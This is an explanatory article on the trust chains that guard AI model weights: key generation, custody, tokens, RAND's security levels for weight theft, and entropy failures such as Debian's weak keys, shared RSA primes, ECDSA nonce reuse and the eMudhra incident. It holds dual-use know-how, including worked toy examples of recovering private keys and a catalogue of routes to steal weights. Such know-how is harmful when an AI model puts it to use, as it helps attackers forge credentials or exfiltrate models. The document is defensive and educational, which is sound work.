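# Authentication trust chains for AI model access: key generation, custody records and expiring credentials

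## What is an authentication trust chain, and what does it guard at an AI developer?

An authentication trust chain is the sequence of steps a computer system relies on when it accepts a request as coming from an authorised party. First, a person or device generates a secret key. Somebody then has custody of the key, which means holding it and keeping others from using it. The chain ends in credentials, which are data such as passwords, certificates and access tokens that people and programs present to prove who they are or what they may do. Online banking and software updates depend on such chains, and so do AI developers. The most valuable thing the chain protects at an AI developer is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer.

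Most knowledge about how such chains work and fail comes from general computer security. AI developers rent the same kinds of cloud storage and buy the same login services as other firms, so their chains work in almost the same way. The consequences of a failure differ more, because a developer cannot undo the copying of a model.

### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Most modern authentication uses pairs of keys. A program generates a large random number, the private key, and computes from it a second number, the public key, which the owner can share with anyone. The scheme is secure only while nobody can, in practice, compute the private key from the public one. To sign a message *m*, the owner feeds *m* and the private key *sk* into a signing algorithm, which produces a short digital signature, *σ*. Anyone with the public key *pk* can compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, *σ*), which returns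 either "accept" or "reject". If even one character of *m* is changed after signing, the result is "reject", and nobody without *sk* should be able to produce a *σ* that passes.

A valid signature therefore proves that someone applied a particular private key to a particular message, but not who did it. Identifying that person requires a custody record, which documents where the key originated, who controlled it, and when anyone used, moved or destroyed it.

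A public key doesn't identify its owner, so an issuer uses its own private key to sign a certificate, a short document stating that the public key belongs to a named party until a given date. Checking the certificate requires the issuer's public key, which may come with a certificate from another issuer, and so on up to a root key. Systems accept the root key because an administrator or manufacturer installed it as trusted, so this last step depends on the installer's care rather than on mathematics.

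A token resembles a certificate but has a shorter life and a narrower purpose. It might record that its holder logged in at 9:02 and may read one storage folder until 10:02. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, like a cinema ticket. An application programming interface (API) key typically works the same way. It is a string that a customer's program sends with each request to a developer's API, the channel through which outside software uses a model.

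Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines what that person may do. A system can get one right and the other wrong. The American standards body NIST covers authentication in its *SP 800-63 Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set requirements for identity proofing (establishing who someone is before giving them an account), authentication itself, and federation, in which one system relies on a login that another system performed. In *SP 800-63B-4*, the volume on authentication, Temoshok, Choong and colleagues (2025) explain that a system can use the result of a login locally or assert it elsewhere. Systems usually use a token to assert it elsewhere.

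### One request from login to loaded model

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer wants to load a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in its training. The sequence below follows that request, combining ordinary industry practice with details from two documents. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes parts of a real system, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, sets out the measures such a system should have.

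The trust chain behind the request begins on the researcher's first day at work, when the security team hands her a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a laptop. The device generates a key pair inside itself, and the company's identity service stores the public key with her name. The chain depends on custody as well as key generation from this point, because the stored record is only as reliable as the check that the person who collected the device was the new employee.

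To log in, she plugs in the device. The identity service sends a new random number, the device signs it, and the service verifies the signature against the stored public key. Because the number changes each time, a thief can't reuse a recording of an earlier login. OpenAI builds this stage on Microsoft's Entra ID, which applies extra checks to risky sessions and detects anomalous logins. For sensitive work, RAND also recommends requiring a touch of the hardware key, either for every interaction or whenever a short interval, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last one.

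She has now proved who she is, but she doesn't yet have permission to do anything. At OpenAI, an internal service called AccessManager sends her access request to human approvers according to a written policy. Access to storage that contains model weights requires more than one approver. Access to a sensitive resource expires after a set period unless someone renews it.

After the approval, the identity service issues a token containing the researcher's name, the storage location, the permission to read and an expiry time, and signs it with the service's own private key. A thief who stole that key could create a valid token for anyone, with any expiry time, whereas stealing the researcher's device would only let the thief impersonate her.

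The storage service then checks the token's signature against the issuer's public key, the named folder against the folder she wants, the permission against the action, and the expiry time against its own clock. In many designs, it doesn't contact the identity service at this stage. This keeps the process fast, but it also means that a token withdrawn at 9:30 may keep working until 10:02.

The weights come back from storage encrypted. RAND recommends encrypting stored weights with a key of at least 256 bits, keeping all keys in a key management system, and requiring authentication before anyone can use a decryption key. A second service therefore makes its own check before releasing the decryption key to the machine that will load the model. In some designs, the machine must first supply an attestation, a signed statement by its hardware about the software it runs. Once the weights are decrypted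 in that machine's memory, the chain has no further checks to apply. Other defences must then protect them, such as OpenAI's rule that traffic can leave the research network only for destinations on an approved list.

### Weights, internal models and the public API

The same chain, or branches of it, guards three different things at an AI developer, and a failure costs something different in each case.

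Model weights are the clearest example of what the chain guards. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), one of the researchers behind RAND's framework argued that weights are the prize because they condense everything expensive about a model. By the estimates he used, GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (here, fragments of words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also escapes the developer's controls, because API monitoring does not cover a model on someone else's computers and further training can remove the refusals that the developer trained in. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts stolen weights,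 which work at once, with stolen research ideas, which are useful only to someone with the computing power and engineers to apply them.

Internal use of unreleased models is a separate asset to guard, because a person or program with access to such a model can use it without copying anything. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's risk framework. OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements, and it cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force whether or not anyone needs them. Many of the requests inside a research cluster come from programs, some of them running code that a model wrote. The chain has to issue credentials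 to those programs as well, with no person present to touch a hardware key.

Developers deliberately open the public API to outsiders. One company quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* said it gives third parties API access to its most capable models so that it keeps control of the weights. API users usually face lighter checks, but the checks get stricter as the stakes rise. OpenAI, which already used hardware keys for its own staff, has extended them to eligible outside users of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to SecurityBrief US.

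A developer can stop further use of a stolen API key, but not of a stolen weight file. Each use of the API key passes through the developer's servers, so if the developer revokes the key (withdraws it before it expires), the next request fails. The thief keeps the answers he has already obtained and the customer may face a bill, but the loss stops growing. A copied weight file can be used without contacting the developer's servers, so the developer cannot block it. Rotation, the replacement of an old key with a new one, does not help either. If the thief took the encrypted file together with its decryption key, re-encrypting the developer's copy does not affect his. RAND cites leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, though it treats only one as a clear case of a leading model getting out for good.

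Stolen credentials can lead to partial theft of the model. Someone with enough API access can train a new model to imitate the old one's answers, a technique known as distillation. RAND points out that an attacker with an employee's credentials might reset the limits on how many queries a customer account can make.

### Who attacks, and by which routes

An outside thief has to obtain a credential or bypass the check, while an insider already holds a valid credential. A state intelligence service can do what the thief does with far more people and time, and can also recruit or coerce an insider. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, as the protection a system needs against each class. The table lists the levels with some of RAND's credential and key measures for each. Each level includes the measures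 of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of one operation | Some measures for credentials and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Password plus text message or app; 128-bit encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professionals trying their luck | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Hardware security keys; 256-bit encryption; all keys in a key management system |
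| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with access | Two approvers for changes to sensitive code; no permanent access; at most 20 people able to copy weights |
| SL4 | Leading state services, routine operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Hardware that protects weights while in use; logs protected in hardware |
| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | No recovery route for lost keys; weights outside production on a fully isolated network |

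This is the origin of the current scale. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker classes unchanged and renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a parallel scale for research ideas. Outsiders also use the levels to rate individual developers.

RAND's placement of insiders at SL3 deserves some caution. It put a disgruntled employee in the same class as a ten-person criminal group because defending against either costs about the same, but it concedes that the necessary measures only partly overlap. The two pose very different problems for an authentication chain, because better login checks hinder the criminals but do almost nothing to stop the employee, who can pass them with valid credentials. SL2 excludes insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest remaining risks for a system at that level.

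The levels draw on a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. Eight target the chain directly. In four of these, attackers abuse properly issued credentials by tricking their holders, guessing passwords, finding credentials left exposed, or using access they already have to collect more credentials. The other four undermine the credential checks through flaws in the cryptography, deliberate backdoors, bugs in the access software, or possession of a secret on which a whole protocol depends, such as an issuer's private key.

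The routes in the first group are cheap. RAND cites a $400-a-month phishing service that gets past common forms of two-step login. It also cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code submissions on the software-sharing site GitHub contained unprotected secrets. Neither figure comes from AI companies, but both plausibly apply to them because their engineers also read email and submit code.

Several attack vectors in other categories can also give an attacker a key. One is a secondary way in, such as an old login interface or a password-reset procedure, that never received the protection of the main one. Another is the side-channel attack, which infers secrets from a machine's power use, radio emissions or sound. Many experts consider it infeasible to leak a whole model that way, because the signal is too slow for terabytes of data, but a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long. Encryption leaves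 the defender with a much smaller secret to protect, but an attacker who can get the encrypted file then needs to steal only that secret. RAND's interviewees also worried about "break glass" access, the emergency permissions that let a few people in operations or legal departments reach all the relevant encryption keys at once.

The framework's feasibility scores summarise expert judgement from 32 interviews and several workshops rather than measured success rates. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, including credential theft, and about what belongs in SL1 and SL2. They disagreed widely about the higher levels: some held that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The scale is therefore a reasonable checklist in its lower half but closer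 to informed opinion in its upper half. It also covers only protection against theft, not misuse of a legitimate API.

### Why a later link cannot repair an earlier one

The storage service in the worked request accepts a token only if its signature verifies, but a valid signature identifies the requester only if the issuer's key is still secret, the login was sound and the enrolment record names the right person. The chain holds only if all these links hold, so it can be no more reliable than its least reliable link. If the links fail independently, the probability that the chain holds is the product of the probabilities for each link, so ten links that are each 99 percent reliable make a chain that is about 90 percent reliable.

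The order of the links also matters, because each link relies on the previous link's output being correct. If an impostor collected the hardware key on the first day, every later login authenticates the impostor, and a stronger signature scheme would not prevent this. If a thief has copied the issuer's private key, his forged token passes the storage service's four comparisons. Requiring tokens to expire within the hour barely hinders him, since he can sign a new one every hour.

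Later controls can still limit the damage when a thief has a token that passes every check. For example, a network that blocks large outgoing transfers may stop the thief, because that control does not depend on the token. RAND builds on this idea by requiring two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Independence is hard to achieve, though. Two approvers make separate judgements, but if they log in through the same identity service, a thief with that service's signing key can forge both approvals. The layers that guard the main copy of the weights also don't protect a spare copy on a forgotten server, which is outside the chain.

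Key generation is the first step in the chain, so no earlier step can catch a mistake there. If the random number used to generate a private key was guessable, an attacker can compute the same key on his own machine without stealing anything. The vault that holds the original and its access records will show no sign of a problem.

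## What makes a key unguessable, and how do entropy sources fail?

A 256-bit key can take 2²⁵⁶ values, far more than any attacker could try. But the key is only that hard to guess if the program that generated it was about equally likely to pick any of them. If the program favours some values, an attacker who knows this will try them first. Cryptographers therefore rate a source of random numbers by how probable its most likely output is.

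### Min-entropy and key length

Min-entropy measures how unpredictable a source's output is. It is defined as *H* = −log₂(max *p*), where max *p* is the probability of the most likely output. A fair coin has a min-entropy of 1 bit. Suppose a source produces bytes (8-bit numbers) and its most likely byte has probability 1/16. Then *H* = −log₂(1/16) = 4, so each byte contributes only 4 bits of min-entropy. If the bytes are independent, the most likely string of 64 bytes has probability (1/16)⁶⁴ = 2⁻²⁵⁶, so a program that needs 256 bits of min-entropy has to collect at least 64 bytes. A poorly written program might stop at 32 bytes because they fill a 256-bit key, but that key would have only 128 bits of min-entropy.

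The calculation depends on the bytes being independent of each other. If each byte repeated the one before it, a 64-byte string would be no harder to guess than its first byte.

Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure, averages over all outputs, so it can greatly overstate how hard a key is to guess. A faulty generator that returns an all-zero key half the time and a perfectly random 256-bit key otherwise has a Shannon entropy of about 129 bits. Its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an attacker who tries the all-zero key first succeeds half the time.

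An attacker who makes *q* guesses succeeds with probability at most *q* × 2⁻ᴴ, where *H* is the key's min-entropy in bits. Key length affects this bound only by limiting how large *H* can be. A key computed from a 15-bit secret has at most 32,768 possible values, whether it is 1,024 or 4,096 bits long. The longer key only makes each guess a little slower.

### From physical noise to a key

NIST's SP 800-90 series describes how to build a trustworthy source of random bits. Part B (2018) covers the entropy source, part A (revised in 2015) covers the algorithm that expands a small amount of entropy into many random-looking bits, and part C (2025) covers how to combine them. None of this is specific to AI, since an AI developer's identity service generates its signing key with the same kinds of processor, operating system and hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for generating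 and using keys) as a bank's.

The process begins with physical noise. Many chips use ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates that flip back and forth at a rate made slightly irregular by heat. A circuit samples the loop as ones and zeros. The designer has to explain why the samples are unpredictable and estimate their min-entropy. A test laboratory then collects a million consecutive samples, runs up to ten estimators on them, and keeps the lowest result. It also restarts the device 1,000 times and takes 1,000 samples after each restart, to catch a source that looks random while running but begins the same way every time.

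Noise sources can break in service, so the device runs health tests continuously. The repetition-count test raises an alarm when the same sample appears *C* times in a row, where

*C* = 1 + ⌈−log₂(*α*) / *H*⌉

and *α* is the false-alarm probability the designer will accept. NIST suggests values between 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻⁴⁰. Take the byte source with *H* = 4 and choose *α* = 2⁻³⁰. Then *C* = 1 + ⌈30/4⌉ = 1 + 8 = 9, so nine identical bytes in a row trigger the alarm. The reasoning behind the formula is short: whatever the first byte was, the probability that the next eight all match it is at most (1/16)⁸ = 2⁻³², which is below the limit. Seven matches would have probability up to 2⁻²⁸, which is above it. A source producing a million bytes a second could still raise a false alarm every 70 minutes or so at this setting, so a fast source needs a smaller *α*.

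A companion test takes one sample and counts how often it recurs in a window of 512 samples. For the same source, the count should average at most 32, and a much higher count means the source has become biased. The two tests detect hardware that has died, stuck or drifted, but they can't detect that an attacker already knows the samples if those samples vary normally.

In the next step, conditioning, a hash function or similar algorithm compresses the raw samples into a shorter string and spreads their unpredictability evenly across it. Conditioning can't create entropy, and compression loses some, so NIST asks for the input to have 64 more bits of min-entropy than the output's length in bits if the designer wants to count the output as fully random. A 256-bit output therefore needs 320 bits of min-entropy, or 80 bytes from the example source, compared with the minimum of 64 bytes worked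 out earlier.

The conditioned string becomes the seed of a deterministic generator. In one NIST-approved design, the generator keeps two secret values, *K* and *V*. It repeatedly replaces *V* with a keyed hash of *V* under *K*, outputs the result, and changes *K* after each request so that someone who later reads the memory can't reconstruct earlier outputs. The generator can quickly supply a busy server with millions of random numbers. But its output contains no more uncertainty than its seed, because anyone with the seed can run the same algorithm and get the same numbers.

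An attacker who learns *K* and *V* can also predict all later output until the generator is reseeded with fresh entropy. NIST allows up to 2⁴⁸ requests between reseedings, a limit too high to give much practical protection. Linux reseeds its generator about once a minute.

### Why tests on the output miss a predictable seed

A generator's output can pass statistical tests for randomness and still be predictable. NIST publishes a set of these tests, which count ones and zeros, runs, repeated blocks and other patterns. If a programmer hashes the numbers 1, 2, 3 and onward with a standard hash function and joins the results, the string passes the tests. Its min-entropy is still zero, because anyone who knows the method can reproduce it.

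If a generator's algorithm is strong, statistical tests on its output cannot reliably detect a weak seed. Designers build a good generator so that nobody without the seed can distinguish its output from true randomness by any practical method. A test that reliably detected a bad seed would be such a method, and would count as a break of the generator. A test on one output also cannot measure min-entropy, because min-entropy is a property of the whole range of seeds the device might have used, and the test examines only the seed it did use.

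The test that works is to guess a seed, run the generator, and compare the result with the public key, as an attacker would. The tester needs some idea of which seeds to try, and in practice that has usually come from reading the source code or comparing keys from many machines.

### Debian's 32,768 keys and the shared primes of 2012

Reading source code exposed a flaw in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. In 2006 a Debian maintainer removed some code from OpenSSL, the encryption library that many servers use, because a debugging tool had flagged it. The removed code mixed random input into OpenSSL's random number generator. Without it, the only input that varied was the process ID, a number Linux assigns to each running program, which by default had at most 32,768 possible values. For a given processor type, key type and key length, a Debian machine could produce only that many different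 keys.

Debian shipped the faulty package in September 2006 and announced the flaw in May 2008, after Luciano Bello, one of its developers, noticed it. Within days, the researcher H. D. Moore had generated every 2,048-bit RSA key that the package could produce on ordinary PCs, along with a set of keys of another type, in about two hours on 31 processor cores. Installing the repaired package didn't replace keys that people had already made, and many had copied those keys to machines that never ran Debian.

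Four years later, Heninger, Durumeric, Wustrow and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, scanned the internet's public address space and compared the keys they collected. The keys came from 12.8 million machines using TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and 10.2 million using SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines. Many were RSA keys. An RSA public key contains a modulus *N* = *p* × *q*, the product of two large secret primes, and its security depends on how hard it is to find *p* and *q* from *N*.

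That difficulty disappears if two moduli have a prime in common. Take the toy moduli 143 and 187. Euclid's algorithm finds their greatest common divisor by repeated division. Dividing 187 by 143 leaves remainder 44, dividing 143 by 44 leaves remainder 11, and dividing 44 by 11 leaves no remainder, so the common factor is 11. Dividing it out gives 143 = 11 × 13 and 187 = 11 × 17. The attacker can then compute the private keys. If the first key's public exponent is 7, its private exponent is a number that, when multiplied by 7, leaves remainder 1 on division by (11 − 1) × (13 − 1) = 120. That number is 103. The same method takes a fraction of a second on two 2,048-bit moduli that share a prime, though an ordinary computer could not feasibly factor either one alone.

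Heninger and her colleagues had about 11 million distinct moduli, which make some 60 trillion pairs. They used an algorithm that multiplies all the moduli together and extracts the common factors from the product, which took hours and avoided testing each pair. It factored 16,717 moduli, giving them the private keys of 64,081 TLS machines (0.50 percent) and 2,459 SSH machines (0.03 percent).

Two random 512-bit primes would never coincide, so the team looked for the cause and found that nearly all the affected machines were routers, firewalls and other devices without a keyboard or screen. Such a device often generates its key on first boot, before it has gathered any noise. The team reproduced this on Linux by disabling the inputs such devices lack, and found a period after booting when the system produced predictable numbers without warning. OpenSSL also mixed the current time, in seconds,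 into its generator during key generation. Two devices that started from the same state would compute the same first prime. If one device's clock then ticked over before the other's, their second primes would differ, leaving two keys that shared one prime, which is the pattern Euclid's method exploits. If the clocks stayed in step, the keys would be identical, and the survey found plenty of those as well. One family of IBM management cards used only nine primes, which allowed 36 different keys.

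These counts are out of date. Linux has since added a request for random numbers that waits until the generator is properly seeded, and manufacturers have patched many of the devices. The conditions are less outdated, because servers in an AI developer's data centre also run without keyboards, and many create keys automatically within seconds of starting.

### Copied machines, repeated nonces and a processor fault

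Restarting a saved machine can undo good seeding. A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, and an operator can save a snapshot of its memory and restart from it repeatedly. The snapshot includes the random number generator's secret state, so two copies may produce the same "random" numbers until something reseeds them. In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) demonstrated attacks that exploited this to expose the session keys of web browsers and the private signing key of a web server. To prevent this, recent versions of the main virtualisation products give each copy a new identifier, and recent versions of Linux reseed when they detect the change. A training cluster may start thousands of machines from one image, so its operators have good reason to confirm that this works on their own systems. An image that already contains a generated key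 is worse, because every copy has the same key and reseeding does not change it.

Randomness matters after key generation as well. In DSA and its elliptic-curve version ECDSA, two common signature schemes, the signer picks a fresh secret number *k*, the nonce, for every message. The signature consists of a number *r*, which depends only on *k*, and

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* × *d*) mod *n*

where *h* is a hash of the message, *d* is the private key and "mod *n*" means keeping the remainder on division by a public number *n*. If the signer uses the same *k* twice, the repeated *r* gives it away, and two equations with two unknowns are enough to find the key.

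A toy example with *n* = 23 shows how little arithmetic this takes. Let the private key *d* be 7, the nonce *k* be 3 and *r* be 5. Signing messages with hashes 10 and 4 gives *s* values of 15 and 13. The attacker sees the hashes and signatures, and subtracts one signing equation from the other to get *k* = (10 − 4)/(15 − 13) = 3. The private key is then *d* = (15 × 3 − 10)/5 = 7.

Heninger and her colleagues recovered keys for 1.03 percent of the SSH machines in their survey because of poor signature nonces, more than 40 times as many as they recovered from shared RSA factors on SSH. In 2010 Sony lost the key that signed PlayStation 3 software because it had used a constant nonce. Nonces that repeat only in part can also expose a key. In 2024 researchers showed that PuTTY, a popular SSH program, had set the first nine bits of its 521-bit nonces to zero for one type of key, and that about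 60 signatures were enough to recover the key. An AI developer's identity service gives each token it signs to the token's holder, and may sign thousands an hour, so a fault like this would leak the service's private key to its own users. Many modern signing libraries avoid the danger by computing the nonce from the private key and the message, so that different messages get different nonces without new randomness. PuTTY also computed its nonces this way, but made an error in the computation.

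Hardware sources have failed too. AMD and Intel processors include an instruction, RDSEED, that returns random bits and a flag indicating whether it succeeded. In October 2025, AMD confirmed that on its Zen 5 processors the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction could return zero too often while the flag indicated success. Gregory Price, an engineer at Meta, had described the fault on the public Linux kernel mailing list. With every core busy and memory under heavy load, he saw more than 10 percent of the calls flagged as successful return zero.

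An output with probability 0.1 caps min-entropy at −log₂(0.1), or about 3.3 bits per call, whatever the width of the output. Eight 32-bit calls fill a 256-bit seed, so if the zeros were independent, the seed's min-entropy would be about 27 bits. This corresponds to a one in 100 million chance of an all-zero seed. Most seeds would have been much harder to guess, so the practical danger was modest except under loads that produced long runs of zeros. AMD said the processor apparently misclassified failures as successes. If so, health tests on the raw noise would not have caught the fault, because they run before that step. AMD issued firmware updates and advised programmers to use the unaffected 64-bit form or to treat zero as a failure and try again.

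### The eight eMudhra keys

The most serious recent case of guessable keys involved eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. A certificate authority is a company that vouches for the keys of websites and software publishers by signing certificates. Authorities usually keep their root key offline and use it to sign a few intermediate certificates, whose keys they use for daily signing. Anyone with an intermediate's private key can issue a certificate for any website, and software that trusts the root will accept it.

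On 30 April 2025, eMudhra generated a batch of 24 intermediate certificates. Markovic (2026) reports in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* that eight of them had private keys with values smaller than 256. Six of the eight were for websites and two were for signing software. In May 2025, another authority, Sectigo, cross-signed all eight, issuing its own certificates for the same keys so that software trusting Sectigo's older root would accept them too.

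The keys were for the elliptic curve P-384. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key is *d* × *G*, where *G* is a fixed public point on the curve and multiplication means adding *G* to itself *d* times under the curve's rules. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to get from the public key back to *d* when *d* is a random 384-bit number. When *d* is below 256, an attacker can compute 1 × *G*, 2 × *G*, 3 × *G* and so on until the result matches the public key in the certificate. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight private keys this way on a laptop in less than a second: 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237.

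The certificates looked normal because a public key derived from *d* = 4 is a valid point on the curve and, as Helme noted, passes every structural check. Sectigo's involvement did not help either. A certificate request normally carries a signature made with the new private key to show that the applicant holds it, and a private key of 4 can produce a valid signature.

A researcher known as Wayne found the weakness on 17 October 2026 while running a check against browser makers' shared database of certificate authorities. To prove it, he used each of the eight private keys to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne". Dennis Jackson published the signatures and matching certificates in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), so anyone could verify them with standard software without having to trust Wayne's account of his method.

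Google received Wayne's report at 18:05 UTC that day, according to *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (Google, 2026). Chrome blocked the public keys instead of particular certificates, which also blocked Sectigo's copies. The dates below come from *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (Jackson, Markovic and the anoni.net community, 2026).

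| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Chrome and Firefox blocked the eight intermediates |
| 18 October | eMudhra revoked its certificates for them |
| 19 October | Apple blocked them on its devices; maintainers of other trust lists received warning |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocked them; Mozilla made the case public |
| 9 November | Apple updated the command-line tools that come with macOS |

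Ordinary browser users were therefore safe within about three days of the report, but other software took longer. Helme lists curl (a common download tool), git, package managers and programs written in Python, Go, Java or Node.js. By default, most of these trust a file of root certificates stored on the machine. They don't check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, or whether it appears in the public logs where browsers expect to find every new one. eMudhra's revocation had no effect on them, so they went on trusting the eight keys until somebody updated the software or the file. Fixes for Go and for Python's main certificate package were available when Jackson compiled his list of patched versions, but the Node.js fix was still pending. From 19 October, Safari on a Mac rejected the certificates, while the built-in curl relied on an old file and could accept them for another three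 weeks.

AI developers depend heavily on this second group of programs. Their automated build systems download software packages all day while holding cloud keys and signing keys, and Helme names such systems among those at risk. To exploit a forged certificate, the attacker would also have had to intercept the victim's connection, as Greig (2026) explains in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. Most casual criminals couldn't do that, but an intelligence service or someone who had already broken into the network could.

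Nobody has reported a forgery. Chrome's team found no website certificates from the eight intermediates in the public logs, and Chrome rejects certificates that are missing from those logs, so a forgery would almost certainly have failed in Chrome. The lack of logged certificates is much weaker evidence for curl or Python, because an attacker targeting those programs had no reason to log anything. For more than 17 months, anyone who looked could have found the keys, and because guessing a key doesn't require a break-in, investigators would have no break-in to find.

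### What went wrong at eMudhra

Google initially attributed the keys to insufficient randomness, and its Chrome Root Program team wrote of "near-zero entropy" in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*. That phrase describes the keys accurately, since a number below 256 has less than 8 bits of min-entropy. But insufficient randomness may not be the cause, because eMudhra's statements suggest that its hardware generated good keys and that something later went wrong with the copies.

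*Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes two of those statements from Mozilla's public ticket. In the earlier one, which it called preliminary, eMudhra wrote that the hardware security module had created the original keys as expected. The company meant to export the keys to data centres in the United States and Europe, so it had approved a change to its usual procedure in order to rehearse "wrapping" (encrypting a key for transport) and "unwrapping". A flaw in the script then led to a second, weaker set of keys. The two sets had similar labels, and staff mistakenly used the weak keys to request the certificates.

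In a later reply to Google, eMudhra gave a different account of the second set. The script had generated each key, wrapped it, unwrapped it and imported it back into the module, leaving two objects with the same label. Staff had not understood that the two objects contained different data, and the certificates belonged to the re-imported ones. By this account, the module had received a damaged copy of a good key pair, rather than creating a second, weak pair as described in the first statement.

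eMudhra's incident report of 10 November adds a detail that fits the second version. During the import, as the anoni.net community relates, the private keys passed through the memory of a Python program on an ordinary computer outside the module. Eight RSA keys from the same ceremony took the same route and came out sound. That counts somewhat against a dead noise source, which would probably have damaged the RSA keys too, though the script may have handled the two types differently.

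The root cause of the eight weak values is not established. They are scattered between 4 and 237 much as random bytes would be. Either a program that kept one byte of a good key and filled the rest with zeros or a generator that supplied only one random byte could have produced them. None of eMudhra's quoted statements identifies the step at which a 384-bit number became a single byte. The company hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, and Mozilla's *eMudhra* ticket was still open on 10 November.

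If the import did cause it, the noise source, health tests and generator could all have worked perfectly, and a rehearsal script would still have replaced their output with the number 4. Hochstein points out that eMudhra needed the export only because some customers wanted their data kept in particular regions, which is itself a security requirement, and that the faulty step was a test.

The uncertainty had consequences for eMudhra beyond the eight keys. On 7 November it also revoked the eight sound RSA intermediates, because it could not show that it had handled them according to its own published rules. The Chrome Root Program concluded that the company had not convincingly shown that the problem was limited to the known weak keys, and announced that Chrome would stop trusting new website certificates from eMudhra's remaining root after 16 November. By then Greig had reported eMudhra's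 withdrawal from the global website-certificate business.

### What a buyer or auditor can check

An AI developer buying a security module or a cloud key service can start with its validation certificates. NIST runs one programme for complete cryptographic modules and, since 2022, another for entropy sources, and publishes the results of both. The developer can check whether the certificate covers the product's hardware and firmware version, and whether the product runs in the configuration the laboratory tested. The developer can also check how much min-entropy the laboratory accepted per output, and whether the software collects enough outputs for the key it is making.

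Certified or approved generators can still produce weak keys. In 2017 researchers found that certified security chips using software from the German manufacturer Infineon had been generating RSA primes with a hidden pattern, which made many of the keys feasible to factor. The flaw, known as ROCA, led Estonia to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. NIST approved a generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, whose output could be predictable to whoever had chosen its constants. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, but NIST did not withdraw its approval until 2014.

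Screening finished keys takes little computation and needs no cooperation from the manufacturer. An auditor can compare a public key with the published list of weak Debian keys, look for the ROCA pattern, and check whether an RSA modulus shares a factor with any of millions of others. For elliptic-curve keys, the auditor can search for small private values. A well-known shortcut covers all values up to 2⁴⁰ in roughly 2²⁰ steps, which takes a laptop seconds or minutes. Either eMudhra or Sectigo could have found the problem this way before signing anything. Passing these checks proves only that a key has none of the known faults, because a weak seed that nobody has thought to try can't be detected from the public key.

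If eMudhra's account of events is correct, an even simpler check would have worked. The module could report the public key for each key it had originally generated, and the staff could have compared that with the public key in the certificate request. Matching labels did not show whether the data matched. The same comparison is worth making whenever a key has moved from one device to another.

Auditors can also test startup behaviour by booting a few hundred copies of the same machine image, having each generate keys immediately, and looking for duplicates and shared factors. This detects the gross failures that Heninger and her colleagues found, along with images that contain a ready-made key. It would usually miss a subtler weakness, such as a generator with a million possible seeds, because 300 copies would be unlikely to produce a repeat.

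The best protection against an undiscovered fault in one source is to mix that source with others. Suppose a program takes two random strings of equal length, *X* and *Y*, from independent sources and combines them with bitwise exclusive-or, which outputs 1 where the two bits differ. An attacker who knows *Y* still has to guess *X* to guess the result, so the mixture has at least as much min-entropy as the better source. If AMD's instruction returns zero, combining it with a good random string leaves that string unchanged. Linux uses a hash function to mix the output of processor instructions with the timing of hardware events. Programs that took their random numbers from Linux therefore had some protection against the AMD fault, unlike programs that called the instruction directly.

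The sources' independence also needs checking. Two software packages that both call the processor's random-number instruction are effectively one source. Order can matter too, because a malicious component that reads *X* before supplying *Y* can choose *Y* to cancel it, and exclusive-or does not prevent this. A buyer who wants independent sources has to ask where each one gets its noise, and whether one supplier or one script can read them all.

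## What happens to the chain if its signature mathematics weakens?

An elliptic-curve public key contains enough information to determine the private key, because only one private number *d* produces a given public point *d* × *G*. An attacker can't recover *d* only because the computation would take too long. If someone finds a fast way to compute *d* from *d* × *G*, it will work even on keys that were generated perfectly at random.

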